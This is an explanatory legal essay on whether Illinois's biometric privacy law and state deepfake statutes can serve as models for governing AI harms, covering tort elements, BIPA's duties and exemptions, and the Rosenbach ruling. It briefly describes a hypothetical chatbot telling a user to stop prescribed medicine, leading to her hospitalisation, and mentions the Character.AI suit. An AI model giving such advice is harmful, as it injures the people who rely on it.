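# Biometric Privacy and Deepfake Laws as Models for Governing New AI Harms

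## What a victim must normally prove, and why AI harms make it hard

Biometric privacy laws and deepfake laws each forbid a particular use of technology or attach conditions to it. The best-known American biometric privacy law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), in force since October 2008. It requires a private company to get a person's written consent before collecting her biometric identifiers, which are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Most deepfake laws are much newer. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that nearly all US states now prohibit nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which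 almost 150 became law.

Legislators who draft at that rate look for patterns to copy, and these statutes are an obvious candidate because they consist largely of fixed rules. A fixed rule names the forbidden or required act in advance: no face scan without written consent, no driving above 30 miles an hour. A standard sets a general test, such as "reasonable care", and leaves a court to apply it to the facts afterwards. A driver who exceeds the speed limit has broken the rule whatever the weather, whereas her compliance with a duty of reasonable care depends on the rain, the traffic and what she could see. (Economists have compared what the two cost to write and to enforce.)

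A legislature can write a fixed rule with or without a harm element, which is any part of a claim or offence that requires proof that harm occurred, was intended or was foreseeable. Deepfake statutes differ on whether they include one. The benefit of leaving it out is clearest from an ordinary lawsuit, where the claimant must prove much more than objectionable conduct.

### The elements of a claim

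A person whom no special statute protects usually has to sue in tort, the law of wrongful injuries. In the United States, this is mainly state law, made mostly by judges, case by case. The most common tort claim is negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, sets out what the claimant must ordinarily prove. First, the defendant owed her a duty. A motorist owes other road users reasonable care, and a doctor owes patients the profession's standard of care. Second, the defendant breached that duty, for example by looking at a phone instead of the road. Third, she suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises. Fourth, the breach caused the injury. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the connection must be direct enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible, which usually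 excludes consequences nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Many lawyers count damages as a fifth element, meaning a loss that a court can turn into money. A careless driver who does $3,000 of damage to a fence may have to pay its owner $3,000.

Two of these elements, breach and injury, are more demanding than they look. Breach is a standard in the sense just given, and judges apply it by weighing the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of the missing precaution, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains. As for injury, a claimant can be worse off without having suffered one in the legal sense. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching handout, she traditionally needed physical injury to her person or property, and courts accept emotional distress alone only in certain circumstances.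 The jury decides whether she suffered any harm, but the judge decides whether the law recognises that kind of harm and can end the case if it does not.

Product liability law does not require a person injured by a defective product to prove that the commercial seller was careless. She must still prove the defect, the injury and the causal link.

Defamation law protects reputation. The claimant must show that the speaker communicated a false and damaging statement about her to at least one other person, and was at least negligent in doing so. For some kinds of statement, she must also prove a specific loss. The Digital Media Law Project, a legal guide for people who publish online, calls falsity the crux of the claim and warns that the details vary from state to state.

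Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy in an 1890 article. In 1960 the torts scholar William Prosser sorted the scattered cases that followed into four privacy torts. He then wrote them into the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of judge-made law that courts widely follow. Intrusion upon seclusion covers intentionally intruding on another's solitude or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Appropriation covers taking another's name or likeness for one's own use or benefit. Publicity given to private life covers publicizing a private matter that is highly offensive and of no legitimate public concern. False light covers publicity that misrepresents a person in a highly offensive way, by someone who knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

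Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, the fullest treatment of the subject, find that courts hearing the four privacy torts tend to presume harm, even when it is purely emotional distress. They criticize courts for adding no new privacy torts since Prosser and for holding rigidly to his elements, which suit prying newspapers much better than companies that collect data. A revision is under way, but it is slow. In 2026, members of the American Law Institute approved the first chapter of *Torts*, its third restatement of this area, but that chapter covers only defamation.

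### A scanned face

An invented case shows how these elements work against a claimant. Ana, a student, walks into a shop where a camera scans her face without anyone asking her. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) describes a real example, a building in downtown Spokane where everyone who enters has their face scanned. Software converts measurements such as the distance between the eyes and the width of the lips into a unique string of code. The newspaper calls the technology "virtually unregulated" in Washington state.

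Ana would struggle to prove injury. She has lost no money, suffered no physical harm, and may not know that her face was scanned, so a negligence claim would fail. Intrusion upon seclusion looks more promising, because liability does not depend on what the intruder later does with what he learns. But the official comments in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977) illustrate the tort with a forced entry into a hotel room, binoculars trained on an upstairs window and the opening of private mail. Scanning a face that is visible in a shop is very different from these. If the shop had promised in a privacy policy not to scan anyone, she could try contract law, but Citron and Solove report that courts have seldom treated such policies as contracts and typically require economic loss anyway.

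Ana has reason to fear a future harm. The shop might pass the code to another company, which might use it against her, perhaps only after the deadline for suing has expired, or might never use it at all. Citron and Solove regard this as typical of privacy violations, in which each person's loss is small or uncertain, the number of people affected is enormous, and courts look at one claimant at a time. Hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to pursue a loss like Ana's alone, so people bring such cases as class actions, if at all.

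In *Rivera v. Google*, an Illinois case about face templates that Google Photos made from uploaded pictures, two claimants testified that they had suffered no financial, physical or emotional injury beyond feeling offended. The federal court dismissed their claims for lack of standing, the requirement that a person suing in a US federal court has suffered a concrete injury. *Rivera v. Google Bolsters Article III Challenges to Privacy Suits* (2019), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the claimants could identify no traditional tort closely related to face scanning without consent. It adds that a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on similar claims against Facebook. The *Rivera* claimants were suing under BIPA, which already set a fixed rule, but they still had to show harm to sue in federal court.

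Even under a fixed rule, a victim must still prove the act. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Amazon and its doorbell-camera company Ring argue that the claimants have not shown that the Familiar Faces feature processed their own faces. A passer-by may find this hard to show because the company holds the records. The same problem could arise with other identifiers. *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers' voice prints* (Robert, 2026) describes a class action by customers who accuse the retailer of illegally collecting biometric information. A caller has no obvious way to tell whether a company has only recorded her voice or has also extracted a voiceprint from it.

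### A fake nude

A month later, somebody at Ana's college takes a photograph from her social media page and uses an AI tool to produce a picture in which she appears naked. This is called nudification, which means altering or generating an image so that an identifiable person appears naked. An account with no real name on it sends the picture to a group chat of eight people.

Here nobody doubts that the victim has suffered, but she does not know whom to sue. She may be able to get account records through a court, at some expense, but if they don't identify the person responsible, the rest of her case cannot help her, however strong it is. A statute against sexual deepfakes does not solve this problem by itself, because somebody still has to find the person who broke it.

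Even if she finds him, each of the older torts fits imperfectly. Publicity given to private life concerns true facts, and the body in the picture is not hers. It also requires communication to the public at large, and under the American Law Institute's comments, telling "a small group of persons" does not count. False light covers falsehoods but also requires publicity. Intrusion upon seclusion does not fit because he started from a picture she had posted and did not intrude on a private place. Appropriation is closer because it can cover non-commercial use of someone's likeness, though some states have limited it by statute to commercial use. Defamation requires only one recipient, but if all eight people in the chat knew the picture was fake, he can argue that it conveyed nothing false about her.

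That leaves intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct, an intention to cause severe distress or recklessness about causing it, and distress that is in fact severe. The claim is very hard to win, but it may succeed in some AI cases. In *Safeguarding human values*, Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024) consider an invented company that lets customers have sexual encounters with a digital replica of a former partner, without the partner's knowledge. They think the partner's distress claim would probably succeed because the misrepresentation is so intimate. Their defendant, though, is a business that can be identified and located. They also find that criminal law would mostly not apply, since stalking statutes commonly require an intention to threaten and nobody in the example intended to defraud anyone.

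### Bad advice from a chatbot

By the spring Ana is anxious and sleeping badly, and she asks a chatbot about the medicine her doctor has prescribed. The chatbot says she can safely stop taking it at once. She stops, and two weeks later she is in hospital. Unlike in the shop, she now has a physical injury and written bills, and she knows which company runs the chatbot.

She must now prove breach and then causation. She had complained to friends about the side effects and read several websites, so she might have stopped anyway, and her illness might have worsened even on the full dose. Cheong and colleagues meet the same problem in a scenario in which a user becomes obsessed with a replica of a former partner and is admitted to hospital for self-harm. They write that a claimant must prove that there were no compounding factors. That slightly overstates the burden, because the ordinary test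 requires her to show only that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, even if other causes contributed. This is still difficult to show when the case involves a person in distress and weeks of private conversation.

To prove breach, she must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, but her evidence is one transcript. The system's reply depended on its training data, its later adjustments and the wording of her question, and she can inspect little of this. Cheong and colleagues call the problem "limited traceability" and object that the burden falls on the person with the least information. In a product liability claim, she would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to identify a defect.

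Courts have been open to some of these claims. When people sued Snapchat over a filter that displayed a driver's speed on photographs, one court concluded that the company could reasonably have anticipated the danger. In 2025 a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia's wrongful-death suit against Character.AI and Google to proceed. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and died by suicide, and her claims included negligence and product liability. The ruling means only that her allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that she had proved them. AI Frontiers, which discusses the case, also describes a Rhode Island bill, pending in 2025, that would have made some claims easier to prove. Where a tort depends on the defendant's state of mind, the bill would have presumed that the AI system had that state of mind unless the developer could rebut the presumption.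 Legislators can therefore help claimants with proof without writing a fixed rule, though claimants under that bill would still have had to show an injury.

### Who enforces, and what a statute could change

Ana has been acting alone, which is called private enforcement because the affected person brings the case. Where the duty comes from a statute, she needs a private right of action, which is a right under that statute to sue instead of relying on a public authority. In public enforcement, a regulator or a state attorney general brings the case, often without having to prove harm to any particular person. But the Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against an "unfair" business practice only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The Commission accepts that a small harm to many people may qualify.

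Public agencies have limited capacity to enforce the law. Citron and Solove cite the federal statute on unwanted telemarketing calls. In one year the public made 47,704 complaints and the Federal Communications Commission issued 23 citations, about one for every 2,000 complaints. Most enforcement of that statute comes from private suits, which Congress encouraged by setting fixed damages for each violation. Citron and Solove conclude more generally that proof of harm is relevant when a suit aims to compensate someone, but not when it aims to deter violations.

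Cheong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying AI harms. They examined five scenarios and found most existing American law inadequate, except for BIPA and California's law on sexual deepfakes. They argue that such laws set rules for industry and protect people "without burdening them with proving the level of harm or causal links". They concede that these laws protect people only within their states. They also rate deepfake laws as a possible remedy in only one of the five scenarios, which suggests another limit. Still, theirs is the clearest argument for using these statutes as models. If a legislature forbids the act itself, courts need not ask what the victim lost, what caused the loss, or how careful the defendant was.

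## What the Illinois biometric law permits and forbids

If Ana had walked into a shop in Illinois, her lawyer could have relied on BIPA's consent rule. The lawyer would instead have asked whether the camera system made a scan of the kind the Act covers, whether the shop or another company controlled it, and whether an exemption applied. Judges spent much of 2026 on these questions.

### Why Illinois legislated in 2008

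The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) begins with the legislature's reasons for passing it. Large national companies had chosen Chicago and other places in Illinois to test biometric payments, including finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. An earlier Senate version of the Act named one of these systems, "Pay By Touch", and also mentioned banks. The legislators worried that a fingerprint, unlike a social security number, cannot be changed after it is stolen. They found that a person whose biometric data gets out "has no recourse" and will probably stop using biometric payments. Many people were already avoiding them. The Act was therefore meant to support commercial use of biometric payments as well as to protect the people who used them.

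The law as passed includes a finding that was not in the Senate version: "The full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known." This finding is especially relevant to AI. A legislature that does not yet know what a technology will do to people cannot easily define the injury for which they may sue, but it can still require companies to tell people about the technology and get their consent before using it.

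The legislators made two other changes to the Senate version. That version defined a biometric identifier as any indelible physical characteristic that "can be used to uniquely identify an individual", and gave iris scans, fingerprints and other identifiers only as examples. The enacted law dropped this general test and made the examples a closed list. The test would probably have covered the pattern of veins in a finger, which the list does not mention. A company can check its product more easily against a list than against a test, but the legislature has to amend the list to cover new ways of recognising people.

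The Senate version had also covered public agencies, with many exceptions, including for police, prisons and driver's licences. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, as passed, left out public agencies and instead set up a 27-member committee to study government use of biometrics. The committee was to report before January 2009, when the section creating it expired.

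### The five duties

Section 15 of the Act imposes five duties, and they work in different ways.

Subsection (a) requires any private entity "in possession" of biometric data to publish a written policy with a schedule for keeping the data and guidelines for permanently destroying it. The company sets the schedule, but it must destroy the data once the original purpose has been satisfied or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. A gym that scans members' fingers at the door, for example, cannot keep the scan of someone who left years ago in case it becomes useful. The company must follow its published schedule unless a court's warrant or subpoena requires otherwise.

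Subsection (b), the source of most of the litigation described below, governs collection. Before a company collects, buys or otherwise obtains a person's biometric identifier, it must tell her in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier, for what specific purpose and for how long, and it must receive a written release from her. Since 2024, the Act has expressly allowed electronic signatures. An employer may make signing the release a condition of employment. The Act does not require a company to show that it needs the identifier, so a shop that gives the required notice can scan the face of every customer who signs a release.

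Consent makes no difference under subsection (c). No company in possession of biometric data may "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" it. Ana could consent to the shop scanning her face, but not to it selling the scan. This is the Act's only absolute ban, but its scope is open to argument because almost every company that collects biometric data hopes to gain from it somehow. Yew and Xiang (2022), in *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*, describe how courts have interpreted "otherwise profit". In *Vance v. Microsoft*, people whose photographs were in a dataset of faces alleged that their data had improved Microsoft's face recognition products. The court dismissed that part of the case because they had not shown that Microsoft shared access to the data through those products. In *Flores v. Motorola Solutions*, the data came from mugshots and was part of a searchable database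 that the company sold, and the court let the claim proceed. A similar claim against Amazon also survived, although Yew and Xiang note that Amazon, much like Microsoft, had probably used the faces only to train its system. They object that the courts look for personal data in the finished product and so overlook its value in building the product. If they are right about how courts read the clause, the Act's strictest provision does little to restrict the use of faces as training data.

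Subsection (d) allows disclosure only if the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction she requested or authorised, another law requires it, or a court has issued a valid warrant or subpoena. The consent to disclosure does not have to be in writing, although consent to the original collection does.

Subsection (e) returns to ordinary negligence law. A company must store, transmit and protect biometric data using "the reasonable standard of care within the private entity's industry". This is a standard in the full sense, so a court has to ask what competent companies in that industry do. The subsection also makes a more definite comparison, requiring the company to protect biometric data at least as well as its other confidential information, such as account numbers and PINs. Legislators had a practical reason to leave this duty open, because any list of approved security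 measures written in 2008 would be outdated by now.

A company can breach any of the five duties without causing harm. (Who counts as "aggrieved" and may therefore sue is a separate question under section 20.) But a claimant relying on subsection (e) must show that the company's security was inadequate, a kind of argument that claims under the other four largely avoid.

### Who is exempt

The Act has many exclusions, and a company's defence can depend on their wording. Biometric identifiers do not include photographs, signatures, writing samples, demographic data, or descriptions of tattoos, height or eye colour. They also do not include X-rays, other medical images, or information captured from a patient in a health care setting. State and local agencies and the courts are not "private entities", so Ana could not use BIPA against a police department. The Act also does not apply to contractors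 "when working for" those agencies, or to financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law that governs how such firms handle customers' data.

Gunnar Optiks sells glasses that it says relieve eye strain from screens. Its website once let shoppers scan their faces to see how the frames would look. When William Clements sued, Gunnar argued that the scans were health care information, not that it had followed BIPA's consent rules. An Illinois appellate court had already rejected one version of this defence in 2024, in another case against the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Privacy Law Doesn't Include Nonprescription Eyewear* (2024), the court held that a person trying on non-prescription sunglasses online is not a "patient" in a "health care setting".

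In federal court, Gunnar relied on the rest of the exclusion, which covers information collected "for health care treatment, payment, or operations" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, set the dismissal aside in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC* (2026). Judge Easterbrook reasoned that the scans helped customers judge how the glasses looked, and that better-looking glasses are not "treatment". He also read "under" to imply that an exempt company must itself comply with HIPAA, and nothing in the complaint showed that Gunnar did. The court left the question open because evidence might yet show, for example, that the feature improved the fit of prescription glasses.

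The financial exemption is wider and can also cover companies that supply technology to financial institutions. Charles Schwab, a stockbroker, uses a system from Nuance Communications to recognise telephone callers by comparing their voices with a stored mathematical representation. Schwab is exempt, so a customer sued Nuance. In *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026), the Seventh Circuit held that Nuance is exempt as well. BIPA takes its definition of "financial institution" from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which refers to activities the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking. A Federal Reserve regulation lists checking the identity of people making transactions as one of these activities, so Nuance counts as a financial institution to the extent that it does this for Schwab's customers in financial transactions. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court,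 had just reached the same result for Pindrop, another voice-recognition company. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the Third Circuit also held that BIPA does not apply when the collection happens primarily outside Illinois.

This exemption fits poorly with the legislature's 2008 findings. The legislature acted because companies were testing biometric payments, yet a bank that identifies its customers by voice, or a vendor doing so for the bank, is now outside the Act. Federal rules apply to the bank instead, but the customer loses the right to be asked in writing before anyone analyses her voice.

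By contrast, a federal court has read the exemption for government contractors narrowly. From 2013 to 2021, the railway company Union Pacific used fingerprint scanners to identify truck drivers at the gates of its freight yards in Illinois. When the drivers sued, the company argued that it was exempt because it had held government contracts throughout that period. It ran commuter trains for Metra, the Chicago area's public rail service, and had agreements with the state to work on bridges and level crossings. In *Ernest Payton, et al. v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2025), federal district judge Jorge Alonso rejected this argument. One of the contracts was to improve a crossing in Steeleville, a small town more than 300 miles from the Chicago yards. He wrote that it would be absurd for that job to exempt the company's fingerprinting for the six months the work lasted. He contrasted an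 earlier state case about a company that ran Chicago's Navy Pier for a public authority and scanned its employees as they clocked in. That company was exempt because employing those people was part of its contract.

A state appellate court adopted the same reading in April 2026. The Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services, Inc* (ISBA, 2026), reports that a contractor need not work only for the government, but is exempt only for violations within the scope of its government work. On 30 September the Seventh Circuit upheld Alonso's ruling. *Truck drivers' class action against Union Pacific proceeds* (Bilyk, 2026) quotes Judge Easterbrook, who called it a "binary choice" whether "when working" means "during the time" or "in the course of". The drivers' case could then proceed, but some questions about the exemption remained open. Union Pacific had also carried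 shipments for the postal service and the Defense Department, some of them through the same yards. Alonso had postponed deciding whether an exemption for state and local contractors can cover federal work and, if it can, whether those shipments were connected closely enough with the scans.

### Photographs, face scans and voiceprints

The Act lists a few biometric identifiers but defines none of them. Face scans caused the first disputes because software usually makes them from photographs, and the Act excludes both photographs and "information derived from" excluded items. On one reading, a company that measures faces in photographs is handling information derived from them and so has no duties under the Act. On the other, "scan of face geometry" covers any such scan, however it was made, and the exclusion applies only to the photograph itself. The second reading makes better sense of the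 Act. Most face recognition starts from an image, so the first reading would leave "scan of face geometry" covering very little.

Yew and Xiang report that courts have generally treated both face templates and facial landmarks as scans of face geometry. A face template is a numerical representation of a particular person's face, good enough to recognise her from different angles. Facial landmarks are points, numbering from five to more than 90, that mark the position of the eyes, nose and mouth. They may not be enough to tell one person from another. The Seventh Circuit has still not ruled on whether the Act covers templates made from photographs. In August 2026, it assumed that the Act does and decided a case against Samsung on another ground.

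A scan can measure the landmarks of a face without revealing whose face it is, which raises the question of whether the Act covers such a scan. *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, concerned "face signatures", the numbers that Facebook's software computed from faces in uploaded pictures. According to *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, a 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the appeals court held that the Act does not cover a signature that cannot identify anyone. The Act's text gives some support to each side. The word "identifier" suggests something that can identify a person. But the legislature removed the words "can be used to uniquely identify" from the Senate's definition, and the enacted list contains no such condition. Only the separate definition of "biometric information", meaning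 data based on an identifier, refers to identifying an individual.

In *Delgado*, Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, says that Meta collected her voiceprint when she made audio calls, sent voice messages and dictated texts. Meta replied that it had only recordings. BIPA does not define a voiceprint, as MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* noted when the case survived its first challenge in 2024. A voiceprint is usually understood as the result of analyzing a recording for pitch, tone, cadence and other features that distinguish speakers.

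In May 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case in Meta's favour. She unsealed the decision the following month, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's commentary, sets out her reasoning. Meta argued that it had never used the recordings to identify Delgado. Illston answered that "BIPA applies if it could." Delgado's evidence that Meta could connect recordings with people through their accounts and through systems that match data by probability was enough to require a trial on the point. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint exists only if the speaker has first given a sample under her own name, but she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

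A test of capability suits a law about identifiers that cannot be changed, because the danger lies in what someone could do with them later, but it also makes the rule less certain and harder to follow. Whether a company may lawfully keep a recording may depend on what other data it holds and how good its matching software is. The same file could be a plain recording at a small podcast studio and evidence of a voiceprint at Meta. As the software improves, more recordings may come within the Act even if neither they nor its wording changes. Lawyers now tell employers to get consent whenever there is doubt, which is presumably good for people who speak on recorded calls.

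### Whose scan is it?

Even when data is clearly a face scan, a defendant breaks the rules on collection only if it collected the scan itself. Samsung's phones come with a Gallery app that finds the faces in a user's pictures, makes a template of each face, and groups pictures of the same person. Users cannot turn this off. Several users sued, alleging that Samsung had published no retention policy and obtained no consent.

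In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026), the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the users' case. Drawing on Illinois decisions, Judge Lee concluded that "possession" in subsection (a) and "collect", "capture" and "obtain" in subsection (b) all require some degree of control over the data. The users had shown that Samsung controlled the software, but had not plausibly alleged that it controlled the templates, which as far as their complaint showed never left their phones. Lee compared the app to a camera lucida, an optical device that projects an image onto paper for an artist to trace. The artist who draws a portrait with it, rather than the manufacturer, captures the person's features.

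Courts had disagreed about this. In 2021 a federal court in southern Illinois let a case against Apple proceed because the users alleged that they could not delete the face data on their devices or disable its collection, and that only Apple had access to it. A state appellate court later ruled the other way on Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking, holding that the user captures her own data with Apple's tools. The Seventh Circuit preferred the second approach, although Samsung's users, unlike those in the state case, said that they could not switch the feature off.

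The ruling favors companies that keep sensitive data on the customer's own device, where they cannot access it, which many privacy engineers would call good design. It is less satisfactory for the friends and passers-by in the pictures. Under the court's reasoning, the phone's owner collects their face geometry, and BIPA's definition of a "private entity" includes "any individual". Read literally, the Act might require the owner to obtain a written release from everyone photographed at a birthday party. The court did not discuss this, and a judge seems very unlikely to accept that reading.

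Seven weeks later a similar case came out differently. Apple's Photos app makes "faceprints", each consisting of 128 numbers, to sort pictures by person. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 30 September ruling by Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the federal court in southern Illinois. Apple syncs faceprints to its own servers with end-to-end encryption and argued that it cannot control data it cannot read. Rosenstengel disagreed, reasoning that a company controls data it can lock, move or delete, even if it cannot read it. She removed from the case the people whose claims rested only on cropped pictures of faces. Whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on users' devices will be decided on the evidence, as will two more basic questions: whether a faceprint is a "scan of face geometry" and whether it can identify a person.

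The two decisions are compatible. Samsung's users could not plausibly allege that their templates had left their phones, whereas Apple's faceprints do reach its servers. The decisions also came at different stages of litigation. The Samsung users lost on their complaint, before they could demand the company's internal documents. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that Samsung knew far more than the users did about how the software worked, but it still placed the burden on them.

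### What is left to argue about

Very few of these cases involved a dispute over whether the defendant had followed the rules. Apple accepts that it had no retention policy for the Photos feature and sought no one's written consent. Gunnar did not claim to have complied, and in Union Pacific's case the only issue before the judge was the exemption. The Act works as its admirers say on this point, since nobody called experts to testify about what a reasonable railway would have done with a truck driver's fingerprint.

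The argument has moved to whether the Act applies. Some of that is a matter of law, which an appeals court can largely settle for everyone. After the *Nuance* decision, the next voice-recognition company working for a broker knows whether the Act covers it, and no future defendant in a federal court in Illinois is likely to escape the Act by pointing to an unrelated government contract. The rest depends on facts about a machine rather than the claimant. Apple's software builds a faceprint the same way for every user, so one trial can decide how it works for all of them. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fails to Shed Class Status in Virtual Try-On Privacy Suit* (2025) reports that in another case about virtual try-on, the Seventh Circuit let customers sue Amazon as a group because the questions they shared outweighed individual ones, such as where each customer had been at the time. A negligence case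 about thousands of separate injuries would be much harder to bring as a group.

These arguments are slow to resolve, however. The case against Apple dates from 2020 and has not yet produced a finding on liability. Most companies settle before a court interprets the law's wording, as Yew and Xiang observed in 2022, so the same doubts arise in the next case.

How clearly the Act applies depends on the product. In the Samsung case, the Seventh Circuit described the Act's "heartland" by listing earlier disputes: a restaurant employee scanning a finger to see her pay stubs, a theme park fingerprinting a season-ticket holder, a worker clocking in by hand scan, and a cafeteria vending machine that takes payment by fingerprint. In these cases a person puts her hand or finger on a company's machine, and she either signed a release beforehand or did not. These uses are close to what legislators were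 considering in 2008. The hard cases of 2026 mostly involve software that analyses pictures and recordings people made for other reasons, often on their own devices. The phrase "scan of face geometry" suggests measuring the distance between two eyes, and a court must now decide whether it also describes 128 numbers produced by a neural network.

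## Suing over a broken rule without proving further harm

Section 20 of BIPA gives a private right of action to "any person aggrieved by a violation", but the legislature did not define "aggrieved". If the word means "harmed", Ana must still prove an injury, and the consent rule helps her very little. If it means that a company has violated her rights under the Act, she can sue over the scan alone. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that the violation is enough.

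### A thumbprint at an amusement park

In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach went online and bought her 14-year-old son Alexander a season pass to Six Flags Great America, an amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois, before he visited with his eighth-grade class. He had to finish signing up at the park, where staff at a security checkpoint asked him to scan his thumb. He then collected a card from an office nearby. The card and his thumbprint together would let him in on later visits. When he came home, she asked for the paperwork, and he told her there was none because the park did "it all by fingerprint now".

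According to the complaint, this was how she learned of the scan. Six Flags had not told either of them in writing why it wanted the print or how long it would keep it, and neither had signed a release. Alexander never went back, but Six Flags kept his data. In 2016 Rosenbach sued on behalf of her son and everyone else whose fingerprints the park had taken. She did not allege that anyone had stolen, sold or misused the print, or that the scan had caused her son financial loss or distress, but she said she would not have bought the pass had she known.

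Six Flags asked the trial judge, Luis Berrones, to dismiss the case because Alexander had suffered no injury. Berrones refused, saying that when someone breaks a law made to protect a person, the damage "may be a penny" but is still damage. In December 2017 an appellate court disagreed, holding that a "technical violation" alone does not make a person aggrieved. Another district of the same court ruled the opposite way in 2018, and the state supreme court settled the matter in January 2019. Six Flags did not contest, for the purposes of the appeal, that it had broken the consent rule, so the justices decided only whether Alexander could sue over the violation and made no finding about what had happened at the park.

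### The two readings

In its *Brief for Defendants-Appellees* (2018), Six Flags argued that dictionaries define "aggrieved" by reference to harm, citing the 2014 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, which has "having been harmed by an infringement of legal rights". It added that the word would be superfluous if every violation counted, because the legislature could simply have let "any customer" sue, as it had in a cable television law. Legislators had acted after Pay By Touch, a fingerprint payment company, went bankrupt and a sale of its customer database seemed likely. Six Flags argued that they therefore feared the misuse of biometric data and had no objection to a park that scanned a willing visitor's thumb and stored the scan safely.

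*Brief of Plaintiff-Appellant Stacy Rosenbach* (Rosenbach, 2018) argued that because the Act has no regulator, nobody can enforce a duty unless private people can sue over it. For example, no one could ever show that she had been injured by a company's failure to publish a retention policy. On the lower court's reading, a company could collect fingerprints without asking anyone and face no claim until something went wrong and a victim found out. Until then, she could not even get an order to delete the data. Rosenbach also replied that the supposedly superfluous word limits lawsuits to people whose own data the company took.

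Kathleen Ryg, who had sponsored the Act in the Illinois House, agreed with her. Ryg was one of 21 legislators who asked to file a brief warning that the lower court's decision gave companies a reason not to comply (Biss, Castro, Martinez and colleagues, *Motion of Bipartisan Group of Current and Former Members*, 2018). The supreme court's opinion does not list their brief among those it accepted, and what politicians say ten years later is weak evidence of what a legislature meant. The 2008 record doesn't help much either. House members asked no questions about the bill and passed it unanimously, according to law professor Hartzog's *BIPA*, an essay on the Act's influence.

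### How the court got from a violation to an injury

Chief Justice Lloyd Karmeier's opinion can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person is aggrieved when someone invades her legal rights, whether or not she loses anything by it.
2. BIPA gives each person a legal right to privacy in, and control over, her biometric data, and the duties in section 15 define that right.
3. A company that breaks one of those duties when handling her data invades the right.

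A person is aggrieved, and can sue, as soon as a company violates her rights under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The Illinois Supreme Court wrote that "no additional consequences need be pleaded or proved."

The definition of "aggrieved" came from *Glos v. People*, a 1913 land case where the court described it as "a denial of some personal or property right". Six Flags pointed out that Emma Glos lost because the foreclosure she wanted to challenge had not clouded her title and so had not prejudiced her. But that also means none of her rights had been invaded, so the case doesn't show that a person whose rights are invaded can still fail to be aggrieved. The justices had better support from other Illinois statutes. The state's consumer fraud law expressly requires "actual damage" for a private person to sue, whereas its law on the confidentiality of AIDS tests lets any person "aggrieved"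 sue, and courts had not required proof of actual damage under that law.

Even so, the Illinois Supreme Court could have read "aggrieved" to require further harm. Illinois's human rights law defines an aggrieved party as someone "injured" by a civil rights violation, and in 2018 New Jersey's supreme court had read "aggrieved consumer" to require harm. The Illinois court called the language unambiguous, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that a unanimous appellate panel had read it to require harm.

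The parties also disputed whether the Act creates a right at all. Six Flags pointed out that the only "right" the Act mentions is the right of action itself. Section 15 imposes duties on companies, and a duty on one party does not always give a right to another. Whether it does depends on the duty. Subsection (b) forbids collecting a person's data without her signed release. She can stop the collection by refusing to sign, so it would be odd to deny that she has a right. Subsection (a) requires a company to publish a retention policy, a duty it owes to anyone who wants to read the policy. The case involved only a violation of subsection (b), but the justices wrote that breaking any of section 15's requirements is enough to sue. A federal court later treated the two duties differently.

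The third premise is that loss of control is itself the injury. The appellate court had called the missing release a technical violation. The Illinois Supreme Court answered that the Act gives people "the power to say no", and that when a company skips the procedure, the right to biometric privacy "vanishes into thin air". That description fits the facts alleged. A 14-year-old boy gave his thumbprint because an adult at a gate asked for it, and his mother, who would have refused, found out afterwards. She lost a decision that the Act had given her, and she could not undo the loss because her son's thumbprint cannot be changed.

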